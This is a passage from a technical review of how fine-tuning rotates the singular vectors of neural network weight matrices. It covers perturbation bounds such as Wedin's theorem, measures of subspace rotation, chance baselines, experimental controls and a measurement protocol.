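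A matrix that isn't square has extra directions on its larger side. The first feed-forward matrix in BERT turns 768 numbers into 3,072, so 2,304 output directions have no input direction paired with them. The left singular vectors can turn into this unused space. The component of the jth vector along an unused direction uᵢ is uᵢᵀΔW vⱼ divided by σⱼ. This formula doesn't include a gap between singular values, because an unpaired direction has no singular value of its own. The right singular vectors already span the whole input space and have no unused directions to turn into, so the two sides of the matrix can turn by different amounts even under a random update.

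### Shared and opposed turning

(a + b)/2 is the rotation that uⱼ and vⱼ share, and (a − b)/2 is the rotation they make in opposite directions. The shared part is divided by the gap σⱼ − σᵢ, so it can be very large when the two singular values are nearly equal. The opposite part is divided by σᵢ + σⱼ, which is small only if both singular values are small.

The two denominators are gaps between eigenvalues of a larger symmetric matrix that has W and its transpose in its off-diagonal blocks. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses this construction. The matrix has eigenvalues σⱼ and −σⱼ for each j (plus zeros if W isn't square), with eigenvectors proportional to (uⱼ, vⱼ) and (uⱼ, −vⱼ). Shared turning mixes (uⱼ, vⱼ) with (uᵢ, vᵢ), whose eigenvalue is σⱼ − σᵢ away. Opposed turning mixes it with (uᵢ, −vᵢ), whose eigenvalue, −σᵢ, is σᵢ + σⱼ away.

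Small examples show how much this matters. The 2 × 2 matrix diag(1.01, 1.00) has those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular vectors lie along the coordinate axes. In the table, a positive angle is a turn towards the second axis.

| Matrix | Update, top right / bottom left | u₁ turns by | v₁ turns by |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1.01, 1.00) | 0.01 / 0.01 | 31.7° | 31.7° |
| diag(2, 1) | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.6° | 0.6° |
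| diag(1.01, 1.00) | 0.01 / −0.01 | −0.3° | 0.3° |
| diag(1.01, 1.00) | 0 / 0.01 | 22.6° | 22.4° |
| diag(0.02, 0.01) | 0.01 / −0.01 | −16.8° | 16.8° |

These angles are exact. For a 2 × 2 matrix whose diagonal doesn't change, the two ratios in the first-order formulas are the tangents of the sum and the difference of the turns. In the top row, the sum has tangent 0.02/0.01 = 2, so it is 63.4 degrees and each vector turns by half of that. The first-order formula would give a = b = 1, or 57 degrees, because it holds only while the update is small compared with the gap. The singular values also move, from 1.01 and 1.00 to about 1.016 and 0.994, although both eⱼⱼ are zero. Mixing pushes the two values apart, which is a second-order effect.

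The update turns the singular vectors by 32 degrees but hardly changes what the matrix does. For any input of length one, the output changes by a vector of length 0.01, about 1% of the output. The same update makes the same change to the output of diag(2, 1), but turns its singular vectors by just over half a degree. The large angle therefore comes from the nearly equal singular values of the original matrix, and a researcher who saw only the angle would badly overestimate how much the layer had changed.

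The size of the update needed to produce a given rotation depends on whether the left and right singular vectors turn in the same direction. Turning both leading singular vectors of diag(1.01, 1.00) by 10 degrees in the same direction requires an update with a Frobenius norm of only 0.0025, while turning them in opposite directions requires 0.49, about 200 times as much. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network II*, similarly conclude that for whole sets of singular vectors, the left and right rotations must stay close to each other if the update is small.

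This matters for interpreting the coordinated rotation researchers have observed in real models, in which left and right vectors turn by nearly the same orthogonal matrix. An update needn't be symmetric to produce it. In the fourth row of the table, the update connects only the first input to the second output, yet u₁ and v₁ turn by almost the same angle. A random update does the same on average. If eᵢⱼ and eⱼᵢ are independent and equally variable, the typical ratio of shared to opposed turning is (σᵢ + σⱼ)/(σⱼ − σᵢ), or about 200 for singular values 1% apart. We should therefore expect any small update to cause coordinated rotation between directions with close singular values, whatever the model has learned. A large opposed rotation between two strong directions would be much more surprising, because only a large change to the matrix can cause it.

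When σᵢ is far below σⱼ, the formulas reduce to a ≈ eᵢⱼ/σⱼ and b ≈ eⱼᵢ/σⱼ. The rotations of the left and right vectors are no longer coordinated, because each depends on a different part of the update.

### What turns a vector in one gradient step

A plain gradient step has ΔW = −η Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ, where the sum runs over tokens, xₜ is the layer's input at token t and δₜ is the error signal at its output. Substituting this into the definition gives

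eᵢⱼ = −η Σₜ (uᵢ · δₜ)(vⱼ · xₜ)

so each token contributes the product of an error component and an input component, the decomposition that Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) use in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*. Since −δₜ is the direction in which the output should have moved to lower the loss, eᵢⱼ is large and positive when the tokens whose inputs contain vⱼ tend to be the ones whose outputs needed more of uᵢ.

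Suppose σⱼ is the larger of the two singular values. Then uⱼ turns towards uᵢ if inputs containing vⱼ co-occur with a need for more uᵢ, or if inputs containing vᵢ co-occur with a need for more uⱼ. When the singular values are close, both kinds of co-occurrence have about the same effect, and they also turn vⱼ towards vᵢ. When σⱼ is much larger, the first kind turns uⱼ and the second turns vⱼ. As uⱼ turns towards uᵢ, uᵢ turns away from uⱼ by the same amount, so the two stay perpendicular.

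In an invented example, v₁ responds to French text and u₁ raises the probability of French words, while v₂ responds to recipes and u₂ raises the probability of food names. The model is then fine-tuned on French recipes, whose words it still gives too little probability. The inputs contain both v₁ and v₂, and the outputs need more of both u₁ and u₂, so all four numbers eᵢⱼ are positive. The diagonal ones strengthen both existing terms. The off-diagonal ones turn the first pair towards v₁ + v₂ and u₁ + u₂, a "French recipe" term, and the second pair towards the contrast between recipes and French.

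If all four numbers are 0.01 and the singular values were 1.01 and 1.00, the vectors turn by 32 degrees. This matches the table because both singular values shift by the same amount, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. If the singular values were 2 and 1, the same update would turn the vectors by 0.6 degrees.

Co-occurrence has to be consistent to have much effect. If more uᵢ would lower the loss on half the tokens containing vⱼ and raise it on the other half, their contributions cancel. The co-occurrence interpretation also assumes that ΔW is proportional to the raw gradient. The formulas for a and b apply to any small ΔW, including one from Adam, but Adam's rescaling means eᵢⱼ is no longer a simple sum over tokens.

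Some pairs of directions probably receive larger eᵢⱼ than others. In a robot-control network, an image classifier and GPT-2, Kallel and colleagues found that the inputs and errors of a new task projected strongly onto singular directions with singular values above the random-matrix range, even before training on the task began. The weight changes that followed were also disproportionately concentrated in those directions. But the leading singular values of a trained matrix tend to lie further apart than those in the middle, so larger eᵢⱼ among the leading directions needn't mean larger angles.

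Over many steps, the vectors keep turning until the off-diagonal numbers reach zero, which happens when the gradient and the matrix have the same singular vectors. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) proves a version of this for a product of several trained matrices. If the product's singular vectors have stopped turning, they must be aligned with those of the gradient.

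### Near-degenerate clusters

When two singular values are exactly equal, the first-order formula for a + b divides by zero, so it doesn't apply. The original vectors were arbitrary, and the update settles the choice. To first order, the new vectors are the eigenvectors of the symmetric part of the update within the cluster, which has entries (eᵢⱼ + eⱼᵢ)/2. Halving the update leaves these eigenvectors the same, so the angle doesn't shrink with the update.

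Singular vectors are almost as unstable when two singular values are nearly equal as when they are exactly equal. The 2020 monograph *Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives an example in which the two values are 1 + ε and 1 − ε, and the update has entries of size ε, with signs chosen so that the resulting matrix has 1 on the diagonal and ε off it. The leading singular vector turns by 45 degrees however small ε is, because the rotation depends on the size of the update relative to the gap between the singular values.

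A large matrix has many such gaps. The singular values of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random entries with standard deviation s run from about 0 to 128s, so neighbours are on average s/32 apart. If we add a second random matrix with entries 1% as large, each eᵢⱼ is typically 0.01s, about a third of the average gap. The singular vectors of two neighbours separated by that average gap then typically turn by about 12 degrees within their plane. If the added entries are 10% as large, each vector mixes with dozens of its neighbours and individual vectors are no longer recognisable. A trained matrix isn't random, and its largest singular values are usually far apart. But in the middle of the spectrum, where the values are close together, even an update that carries no information can rotate the vectors a long way.

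When two singular values are nearly equal, an update can also appear to rotate singular vectors that haven't moved. Adding 0.02 to the second diagonal entry of diag(1.01, 1.00) gives diag(1.01, 1.02). Both off-diagonal entries are still zero, so every singular vector stays on its axis. But software lists singular values from largest to smallest, so the old second vector now comes first, and comparing the leading vectors before and after the update gives an angle of 90 degrees.

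In their reinforcement learning study *ISO*, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) account for this instability by basing their formal conclusions on subspaces. They plot angles between individual vectors only as a rough check.

### What the bounds guarantee

The first-order formulas require every eᵢⱼ and every gap. Three classical results give guarantees for any update from its size alone. Below, ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm of the update.

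Weyl's inequality covers the singular values. For every i,

|σᵢ(W + ΔW) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ ‖ΔW‖

No gap appears in it. Singular values are therefore stable even inside a cluster, where the vectors can turn freely.

We measure how far singular vectors turn by the rotation of the subspace they span. Let θ be the largest angle that any direction in the old subspace makes with the new subspace. For a single vector, θ is the ordinary angle between the old and new vectors, ignoring sign.

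The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 concerns symmetric matrices and the subspaces that their eigenvectors span. It states that sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖/Δ, where Δ separates the old eigenvalues belonging to the subspace from the new eigenvalues outside it. (The theorem requires one of these two groups to fit in an interval that the other group stays at least Δ away from.)

Wedin extended this to singular vectors in 1972. If ‖ΔW‖ is smaller than the gap σₖ − σₖ₊₁, then for the top-k subspaces on both the left and the right,

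sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖ΔW‖)

The denominator subtracts ‖ΔW‖ because the update can shrink the original gap by up to that amount. By Weyl's inequality, it can move the singular values outside the subspace towards those inside it by at most ‖ΔW‖.

A sine never exceeds 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous, meaning it rules out no angle. Wedin's bound reaches 1 when ‖ΔW‖ is half the gap. For diag(2, 1) and the symmetric update in the table, the bound is 0.58 degrees and the true angle is 0.57. For diag(1.01, 1.00), the update is as large as the gap, so the theorem doesn't apply. The table lists three updates of exactly this size to that matrix, which turn its singular vectors by about 32, 22.5 and 0.3 degrees. When the bound is vacuous, the sizes of the update and the gap therefore can't show whether the vectors turned far.

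*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Wedin's theorem to argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards limits the rotation of the top-k subspaces by keeping each update small. The paper divides ‖ΔW‖ by the original gap without first subtracting ‖ΔW‖ from that gap, and the resulting bound can fail. For example, suppose we add the matrix with rows (−0.0032, 0.0024) and (0.0024, 0.0032) to diag(1.01, 1.00). The update has norm 0.004 and the gap is 0.01, so the paper's bound on the sine of the rotation angle is 0.4, but the leading singular vectors turn by 26.6 degrees, which has a sine of 0.447. Wedin's bound is 0.667. The two bounds are close when the update is much smaller than the gap, and the general point that smaller updates permit less rotation still holds.

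The more serious difficulty is that the gaps seem too small for either version to be useful in language models tuned with LoRA. Xie and Alanwar found that the update exceeded half the gap in all of their scans. Wedin's theorem also gives the same bound for two updates with the same norm, however the model was trained, so it can't by itself explain why one training method would rotate a subspace less than another.

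The bound is pessimistic partly because it allows for an update in the worst possible direction. A random 4,096 × 4,096 update whose entries have standard deviation s has a spectral norm of about 128s, but the numbers eᵢⱼ that determine how far the singular vectors turn are typically only about s. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) uses this difference to prove tighter bounds for random noise, which remain informative at gaps where Wedin's are loose or vacuous. The improvement is greatest when the original matrix has low rank, but weight matrices typically have full rank.

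Wedin's theorem also gives a single bound for both the left and right singular vectors. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) derives a separate bound for each, which suits rectangular matrices, where only one side has unused directions to turn into.

### Stable subspaces with unstable vectors

The only gap in Wedin's bound is the one between the last singular value in the subspace and the first one outside it. Gaps inside the subspace don't appear because rotating the singular vectors within it leaves the subspace unchanged. For example, if v₁ and v₂ rotate within their plane, they still span that plane.

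The matrix diag(1.01, 1.00, 0.50) has a small gap between its first two singular values and a large gap between the second and third. Adding 0.01 to every off-diagonal entry turns the leading singular vector by 32 degrees, nearly all of it towards the second. The plane that the first two vectors span tilts by only 1.6 degrees, because the third singular value is 0.50 below the second. Wedin's bound limits the plane's tilt to 2.4 degrees, but it does not limit how far the leading vector can turn.

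*An exact sinΘ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (Lyu and Wang, 2020) gives formulas for the exact rotation rather than a bound on it. Every denominator has the form σ̃ⱼ² − σᵢ², where σ̃ⱼ is a singular value of the new matrix, σᵢ is one of the old matrix, and the two lie on opposite sides of the cut. The formulas also show that a vector with a large singular value rotates out of the old subspace less than one whose singular value is just above the cut, because the larger value is further from those below the cut.

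The sum of a matrix's largest singular terms can stay almost the same even when an update turns the individual vectors. Suppose two singular values are nearly equal and the update turns both pairs of vectors by the same rotation. The two terms still add up to almost the same matrix because the left and right rotations cancel. Lyu and Wang find this kind of cancellation in their bound on how much a matrix's best rank-k approximation can change. When a gap separates the k-th singular value from the next, the bound is proportional to the size of the update and doesn't depend on the spacing among the first k singular values.

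How much an update rotates the top-k subspace depends on the choice of k. Researchers often set k to a round number or a fixed share of the spectrum, and if the spectrum declines smoothly, σₖ and σₖ₊₁ may be almost equal. A tiny update can then swap the kth and (k+1)th singular vectors, which makes the largest angle between the old and new top-k subspaces 90 degrees even though the other k − 1 directions have not moved.

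## Measuring rotation between two versions of a model

The same small update can appear to rotate a matrix's singular vectors by 90 degrees or not at all, depending on the measure. Two examples show this, both starting from the earlier matrix diag(1.01, 1.00, 0.50).

The first update, the "swap", adds 0.02 to the second diagonal entry, so the first two singular vectors exchange ranks without turning. The second, the "mix", adds 0.01 to each of the two off-diagonal entries that connect the first two directions, which turns both vectors by 31.7 degrees, as in the 2 × 2 case. The swap changes the matrix by 1.3% of its Frobenius norm and the mix by 0.9%, so a good measure of how much the matrix has changed should be small for both.

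Below, W is the original matrix, W′ is the fine-tuned one, and a prime marks anything that belongs to W′, such as its singular vectors and values. V_k is the matrix whose columns are the first k right singular vectors. Every formula for V also works for the left singular vectors, with U in place of V.

### Comparing vectors one at a time

The simplest measure is the cosine between vectors of equal rank,

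cᵢ = |vᵢ · vᵢ′|

where the absolute value removes the arbitrary sign. For the first two vectors it is 0 in the swap and 0.85 in the mix. The swap result is an artefact of sorting, and Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, give it as a reason to compare subspaces instead. Zhu and colleagues add in *ISO* that unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. An average equal-rank angle close to 90 degrees therefore mostly means that the ranks no longer correspond.

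Taking the absolute values of the left and right cosines separately can also hide a real change. Suppose fine-tuning reverses a weak term, so that the input vᵢ now produces −0.01uᵢ instead of 0.01uᵢ. Singular values can't be negative, so the SVD of W′ flips one of the two vectors and keeps the other. Both absolute cosines are then 1, despite the reversal. The product (uᵢ · uᵢ′)(vᵢ · vᵢ′) is −1 here, and it doesn't depend on the SVD's arbitrary choice of sign, because flipping both uᵢ′ and vᵢ′ leaves it unchanged.

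The full similarity matrix S = VᵀV′ contains the cosine of every old vector with every new one. In the swap it has two ones off the diagonal, which shows where each vector went. In the mix it has a 2 × 2 block with 0.85 on the diagonal and ±0.53 off it. For a matrix 4,096 wide S has 16.8 million entries, so researchers usually keep only the best match for each new vector:

bⱼ = maxᵢ |vᵢ · vⱼ′|

The swap gives a best match of 1 for every vector. Shuttleworth and colleagues use this measure to define an intruder dimension as a leading singular vector of the updated weights whose best match falls below a set threshold.

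Best matches deal with swaps but not with mixing. The mix still gives 0.85, and larger clusters are much worse. If an update thoroughly mixes 100 nearly tied vectors, the typical best match is only about 0.28, even though the vectors span the same subspace as before. One remedy is to add up the squared cosines of vⱼ′ with all the old vectors in the cluster. The sum is 1 as long as vⱼ′ stays inside their span. (Several new vectors can also share one old vector as their best match. A one-to-one matching prevents this.)

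### Comparing subspaces

Principal angles compare the top-k subspaces as wholes. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in the old subspace and any direction in the new one. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to θ_k. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of V_kᵀV_k′. Flipping the signs of the columns of V_k or V_k′, reordering them, or rotating them within their subspace multiplies this product by an orthogonal matrix, which does not change its singular values.

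For k = 2, both angles are 0 degrees in the swap and the mix because the first two vectors still span the same plane. For k = 1, the angle is 90 degrees in the swap and 31.7 degrees in the mix.

Several other measures are summaries of these angles. The projector P_k = V_kV_kᵀ takes a vector to its component in the subspace. The singular values of P_k − P_k′ include each sin θᵢ twice, as *Random projections of random manifolds* (2016) notes, so the Frobenius distance between the projectors is

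‖P_k − P_k′‖_F = √(2 Σ sin²θᵢ)

and the spectral distance is the sine of the largest angle, a relation that *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) also states.

Procrustes alignment looks for the orthogonal k × k matrix R that brings V_kR closest to V_k′. If V_kᵀV_k′ has the SVD ASBᵀ, the best choice is R = ABᵀ, and the distance that remains is

min_R ‖V_k′ − V_kR‖_F = √(2k − 2 Σ cos θᵢ)

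*No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) uses this distance and describes it as a correction for arbitrary signs, but the formula corrects for more than signs. In the swap with k = 2, choosing signs alone leaves a distance of 2, the largest possible, while the best R reduces it to 0.

These summaries weight the angles differently. If one direction out of 512 turns by 90 degrees and the rest don't move, the spectral distance between projectors is 1, its maximum, but the mean angle is only 0.18 degrees. "Overlap" can mean the mean cosine of the principal angles or the mean squared cosine, and the two can differ a lot. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) specifies that it uses the mean cosine.

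Subspace measures can also miss a large change, because they don't depend on which input direction goes with which output direction. The matrix with rows (0, 1.00, 0), (1.01, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.50) sends the first input to the second output and the second input to the first output. The change from the original matrix has a Frobenius norm of 2.01, more than the original's norm of 1.51. But for k = 2, every principal angle is 0 for both the input and output subspaces.

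Procrustes alignment detects this if the same matrix R must fit both the left and right singular vectors. Minimising ‖U_k′ − U_kR‖² + ‖V_k′ − V_kR‖² leaves a distance of 2, out of a maximum of 2.83. The distance is 0 for the swap and the mix because their left and right vectors turn together. The joint fit therefore also tests directly for coordinated rotation.

### Where the update lies

Another approach skips the new singular vectors and asks how much of the update falls inside the old top-k subspaces. The share of its energy, or squared Frobenius norm, is

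‖U_kᵀ ΔW V_k‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖_F²

which is the sum of eᵢⱼ² over the first k rows and columns, divided by the sum over all of them. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the numerator as a training penalty.

*GCPO* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the energy into four blocks, according to whether the input side and the output side lie inside or outside the top-k subspaces. It defines "overlap" as the energy in the three blocks where at least one side lies inside.

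Computing an energy share doesn't require an SVD of W′, so the share can't jump when two singular values of W′ swap ranks. But the share isn't an angle, and it doesn't depend on the size of the update, so doubling ΔW leaves it unchanged.

Energy inside both top-k subspaces changes the top singular values or mixes their vectors, but leaves the subspaces in place. To first order, only the two blocks with one side inside and one side outside turn the subspaces. Energy outside both subspaces has no effect on them until it lifts another singular value above the kth. For example, in the swap with k = 1, the whole update lies outside both subspaces, so the overlap is zero, yet the top-1 subspace turns by 90 degrees.

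| Measure | Swap, k = 1 | Swap, k = 2 | Mix, k = 1 | Mix, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-rank cosine, mean of first k | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Best-match cosine, mean of first k | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Largest principal angle | 90° | 0° | 31.7° | 0° |
| Projector distance, spectral | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Projector distance, Frobenius | 1.41 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Procrustes distance | 1.41 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
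| Update energy inside both subspaces | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Update energy inside at least one | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For a matrix that has moved by about 1%, all the subspace measures show a large change with k = 1 and none with k = 2.

### Keeping every singular vector

Keeping all the singular vectors of a square matrix, instead of choosing a smaller k, makes the comparison uninformative. The d right singular vectors of a d × d matrix span the whole space both before and after the update. VᵀV′ is therefore an orthogonal matrix, its singular values are all 1, and every principal angle is zero whatever the update. The projector and Procrustes distances are also zero, and the energy share is 100%. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* notes that its penalty becomes the plain squared distance ‖ΔW‖_F² when all the vectors are kept.

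If all the singular vectors of a rectangular matrix are kept, the angles between subspaces must be zero only on the smaller side. With 1,024 outputs and 4,096 inputs, the left vectors span the whole output space in both versions, so the angles between the left subspaces must be zero. The right vectors span only a quarter of the input dimensions, so their subspace can still rotate. Zhu and colleagues keep at most 90% of the vectors in *ISO* because keeping them all would force angles to zero.

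Even on the larger side, the update limits how far the complete set can turn. The original W reads nothing outside its own input subspace, so whatever W′ reads there must come from ΔW. If every direction in the new subspace is at least θ_min away from the old one, that part of W′ has a norm of at least sin θ_min times the norm of W′. Hence

sin θ_min ≤ ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W′‖_F

This inequality is a useful check on a published result. Jin and colleagues compared all the singular vectors of the first layer's key matrix before and after training. The smallest principal angle was around 25 to 30 degrees, the others rose smoothly to 90, and the curves for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning coincided. An earlier paper with the same first author, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), describes the same curve for a matrix that expands the vector in the first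 feed-forward layer, and concludes that the two kinds of training rotate the vectors in virtually the same way.

A smallest angle of 25 degrees requires an update at least 42% as large as the fine-tuned matrix. The later paper used a learning rate of one millionth for supervised fine-tuning, which makes such a large change very hard to believe. Jin and colleagues call the pattern unresolved, but comparing it with what chance would produce suggests a cause.

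### Chance levels

A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions has a typical cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with any fixed direction. Its largest absolute cosine with a basis of 4,096 perpendicular vectors is about 0.06. A new singular vector whose best match among the old ones has a cosine of 0.3 is therefore clearly related to that old vector.

The overlap expected by chance between two subspaces depends on their dimension. The squared length of a unit vector's projection onto a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space averages k/d, so the mean squared cosine of the principal angles between two random k-dimensional subspaces is also k/d. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) derives the full distribution of these angles for large dimensions. When k is at most half of d, the formula implies that the angles fill the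 range from 90° − 2 arcsin √(k/d) to 90°.

| k, out of 4,096 | Mean squared cosine | Mean cosine | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.11 | 76° |
| 512 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 49° |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 30° |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0° |

When k = d/2, the principal angles between unrelated subspaces are spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees (Aubrun). When k is larger, the subspaces must intersect. For example, two unrelated subspaces of dimension 0.9d share at least 0.8d dimensions, so at least eight out of nine principal angles are zero.

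The key matrices in the Llama model that Jin and colleagues trained are 1,024 × 4,096, and the matrices that expand the vector in its feed-forward layers are 14,336 × 4,096. For two unrelated subspaces of these sizes, the angles would rise to 90 degrees, starting from 30 for the key matrix and 25 for the feed-forward one. If the plots are for Llama, the published curves are about what chance would produce, which would also explain why the two training methods gave the same curve. The most likely explanation is a fault in the comparison, so the curves shouldn't count as evidence that fine-tuning rotates these matrices or that the two methods rotate them similarly.

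Energy shares have chance levels too. For an m × n matrix, an update with no preferred direction puts an average share of k²/(mn) inside both subspaces. The share inside at least one is

1 − (m − k)(n − k)/(mn)

Yang and colleagues subtract this second quantity from their overlap, which they measure at every step of reinforcement learning. (*ISO* uses the same kind of isotropic reference for changes in singular values.) The correction can reverse how a raw number should be read. In Qwen3-8B, an average of 93.8% of the update energy lay outside both subspaces. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the remaining 6.2% is what chance would give at k = 128, so it would not show that the updates avoided the leading directions. At k = 8, the value used in the training method that Yang and colleagues build on this measure, chance would give 0.4%, and 6.2% would be about sixteen times as much.

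### Choosing k

In the swap and the mix, k = 2 gave stable results because the spectrum's one large gap is between the second and third singular values. A large weight matrix often has no gap that makes the choice of k obvious.

Thomas shows that when the cut falls in a flat part of the spectrum, differences between samples of data can look like rotation. The study tested GaLore, an optimiser that saves memory by projecting each gradient onto its top-r left singular subspace and recomputes that subspace at intervals. In the small model Pythia-160M with r = 128, consecutive subspaces differed by 0.742 of the maximum Procrustes distance. Thomas then split a single batch of text into two halves and computed a subspace from each at the same training step. These two subspaces differed by 0.725 of the maximum. Aubrun's formula gives about 0.81 for unrelated subspaces of this size (128 out of 768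 dimensions).

So nearly all of the apparent rotation was sampling noise. The other half of the batch reproduced only about 39 of the 128 directions. Neighbouring singular values at the cut differed by about 0.5%, and averaging over more text did not produce a larger gap. These are subspaces of gradients, which, unlike stored weights, depend on the sample of text. But subspaces of both are equally sensitive to a cut made where the singular values have no clear gap.

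In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues include a matrix only if σₖ is larger than σₖ₊₁ both before and after training. This makes the top-k subspace unique but not necessarily stable, because the gap can be arbitrarily small. For stability, the gap has to be large compared with the part of the update that mixes the top k singular directions with the rest. Zhu and colleagues also repeat the analysis with k at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the total number of singular values, which is a more useful precaution.

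Sweeping k can show that a result depends on one cutoff. Jin and colleagues report that, after supervised fine-tuning, the right singular vectors rotated by 0.88 degrees at k = 384 and 13.9 degrees at k = 512. If these are the largest angles, a near-tie between the 512th and 513th singular values could explain the jump. If they are means, one swapped vector could add at most 0.18 degrees (90/512), so many directions must have moved. The gap between adjacent singular values at each k and the full list of angles would show which explanation is right.

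When the spectrum has no usable gap, showing results for the whole range of k is better than picking one value. Researchers should also choose k from the original matrix before they look at the update, because otherwise they can easily find a k that makes almost any pair of checkpoints look stable or unstable.

### Controls

Chance levels for random subspaces are the values expected when two sets of directions are unrelated. Fine-tuning usually changes a matrix far too little to make its singular vectors unrelated to the originals, so a random update of the same size as ΔW is a more relevant baseline. Adding this random update to W and measuring the rotation shows how much of the observed angle follows from the size of ΔW and the spacing of the singular values.

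A random control for an update ΔW should match more than its Frobenius norm. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 update has a spectral norm 32 times as large as a Gaussian random matrix with the same Frobenius norm, so it can push a new direction into the top k much more easily. A better control keeps the singular values of ΔW and replaces its singular vectors with random ones, which preserves both norms and the rank. Repeating a measurement with a random subspace of the same dimension also helps test whether the top-k subspace is special. Yang and colleagues include both a norm-matched update and a random subspace in one of their experiments.

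Repeating the training from the same checkpoint with a different random seed shows which part of the rotation is reproducible. If two runs move a subspace by the same small distance in independent directions, the distance between their endpoints will be about √2 times the distance each moved from the start. A smaller distance between endpoints means the runs share part of the rotation. The comparison must include the starting checkpoint. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* compares only the final factors of differently configured runs, and cautions that this doesn't establish how far any factor moved during training. It also notes that pairs of runs are not independent when they share an endpoint. The ten pairs formed from five runs therefore don't provide ten independent measurements.

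Storing weights at low precision can distort the measured update, ΔW. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers are between 0.4% and 0.8% apart. Figures in *ISO* for a reinforcement learning run of over 3,000 updates imply that the whole run changed the weights by roughly 0.3% of their norm. When the starting weights are already in bfloat16, saving the result in that format erases changes smaller than half the gap between neighbouring numbers and rounds the others to a whole number of gaps. The resulting error in ΔW can be large relative to ΔW itself. If the training run kept a higher-precision copy of the weights, comparing its singular vectors with those of the rounded copy gives the size of this error directly.

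Rounding can also raise the measured rank of an update that should have low rank. In the prompt-learning study, saved products of nominal rank 4 had a measured rank of 16 because rounding had left small residues in them. With LoRA, it is therefore safer to rebuild the update from B and A at high precision than to subtract two saved models.

The last step can also lose small angles, because it takes an arccosine, which is very sensitive to rounding when its input is near 1. The smallest nonzero angle it can return is about 0.02 degrees in single precision and about 5 degrees in bfloat16. Computing the sines of the angles instead avoids this. The sines are the singular values of V_k′ − V_kV_kᵀV_k′, the part of the new vectors that lies outside the old subspace.

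Finally, an average over the whole model can hide where rotation occurs. Yang and colleagues found that episodes of high overlap were concentrated in some layers, often the middle and upper ones. Averages over different types of matrix are also hard to interpret because the overlap expected by chance depends on the matrix's shape. At k = 1,024, the singular vectors of Llama's key matrix span the whole output space, so the angles there must be zero, while those of a square query matrix of width 4,096 span only a quarter of the dimensions.

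### A short protocol

1. Take checkpoints from just before and just after the training stage in question, at the highest precision available. Decompose them in double precision, and for attention heads use the query-key and value-output products where possible.
2. Report the size of the update relative to the matrix, and the spectral gap at each k, before reporting any angle.
3. Choose k at a gap in the original spectrum, or show a range of values if there is no clear gap. Don't keep a complete basis on the side being measured.
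4. Give the distribution of principal angles for both the left and the right subspaces, including the largest angle. For claims about individual vectors, show the relevant part of the similarity matrix, and for claims about coordinated rotation, fit one R to both sides.
5. Repeat the measurement with several random updates that have the same singular values as ΔW, with a second training seed, and with a copy rounded to the storage format.
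6. Report each layer and matrix type separately, next to the chance level for its shape. If the trained update turns the vectors no further than the random ones do, attribute the angle to the size of the update and the spacing of the singular values.

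## How singular vectors form and settle during training

Before training, a weight matrix is random. Its singular vectors point in arbitrary directions, and its singular values lie close together. The directions that fine-tuning later rotates, and the gaps between singular values that limit this rotation, therefore have to form during the original training. Two studies calculate when a learned direction first separates from the random ones. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem for a single linear layer, and *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) covers very wide deep networks. Both belong to a line of work that began with linear networks, where exact solutions are possible. For ordinary networks, the evidence comes mostly from measurements.

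### Linear networks learn strong directions first

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied networks with no nonlinear function between the layers. The simplest has two matrices and computes W₂W₁x. It can represent only linear maps, but its training is nonlinear because the gradient of each matrix depends on the other matrix.

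The input-output correlation M is the average of yxᵀ over the training examples, where x is the input and y is the target output. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, M is the best linear map for the task. The SVD of M splits the task into modes sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, each of which pairs one input pattern vᵢ with one output pattern uᵢ.

The exact solution needs a special start. W₁ must read along the vᵢ, W₂ must write along the uᵢ, and each mode must have its own hidden direction, perpendicular to the others. The modes then don't interact. If both matrices also give a mode equal strength, its strength aᵢ in the product W₂W₁ obeys

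τ daᵢ/dt = 2aᵢ(sᵢ − aᵢ)

where τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

aᵢ(t) = sᵢ / (1 + (sᵢ/aᵢ(0) − 1) e^(−2sᵢt/τ))

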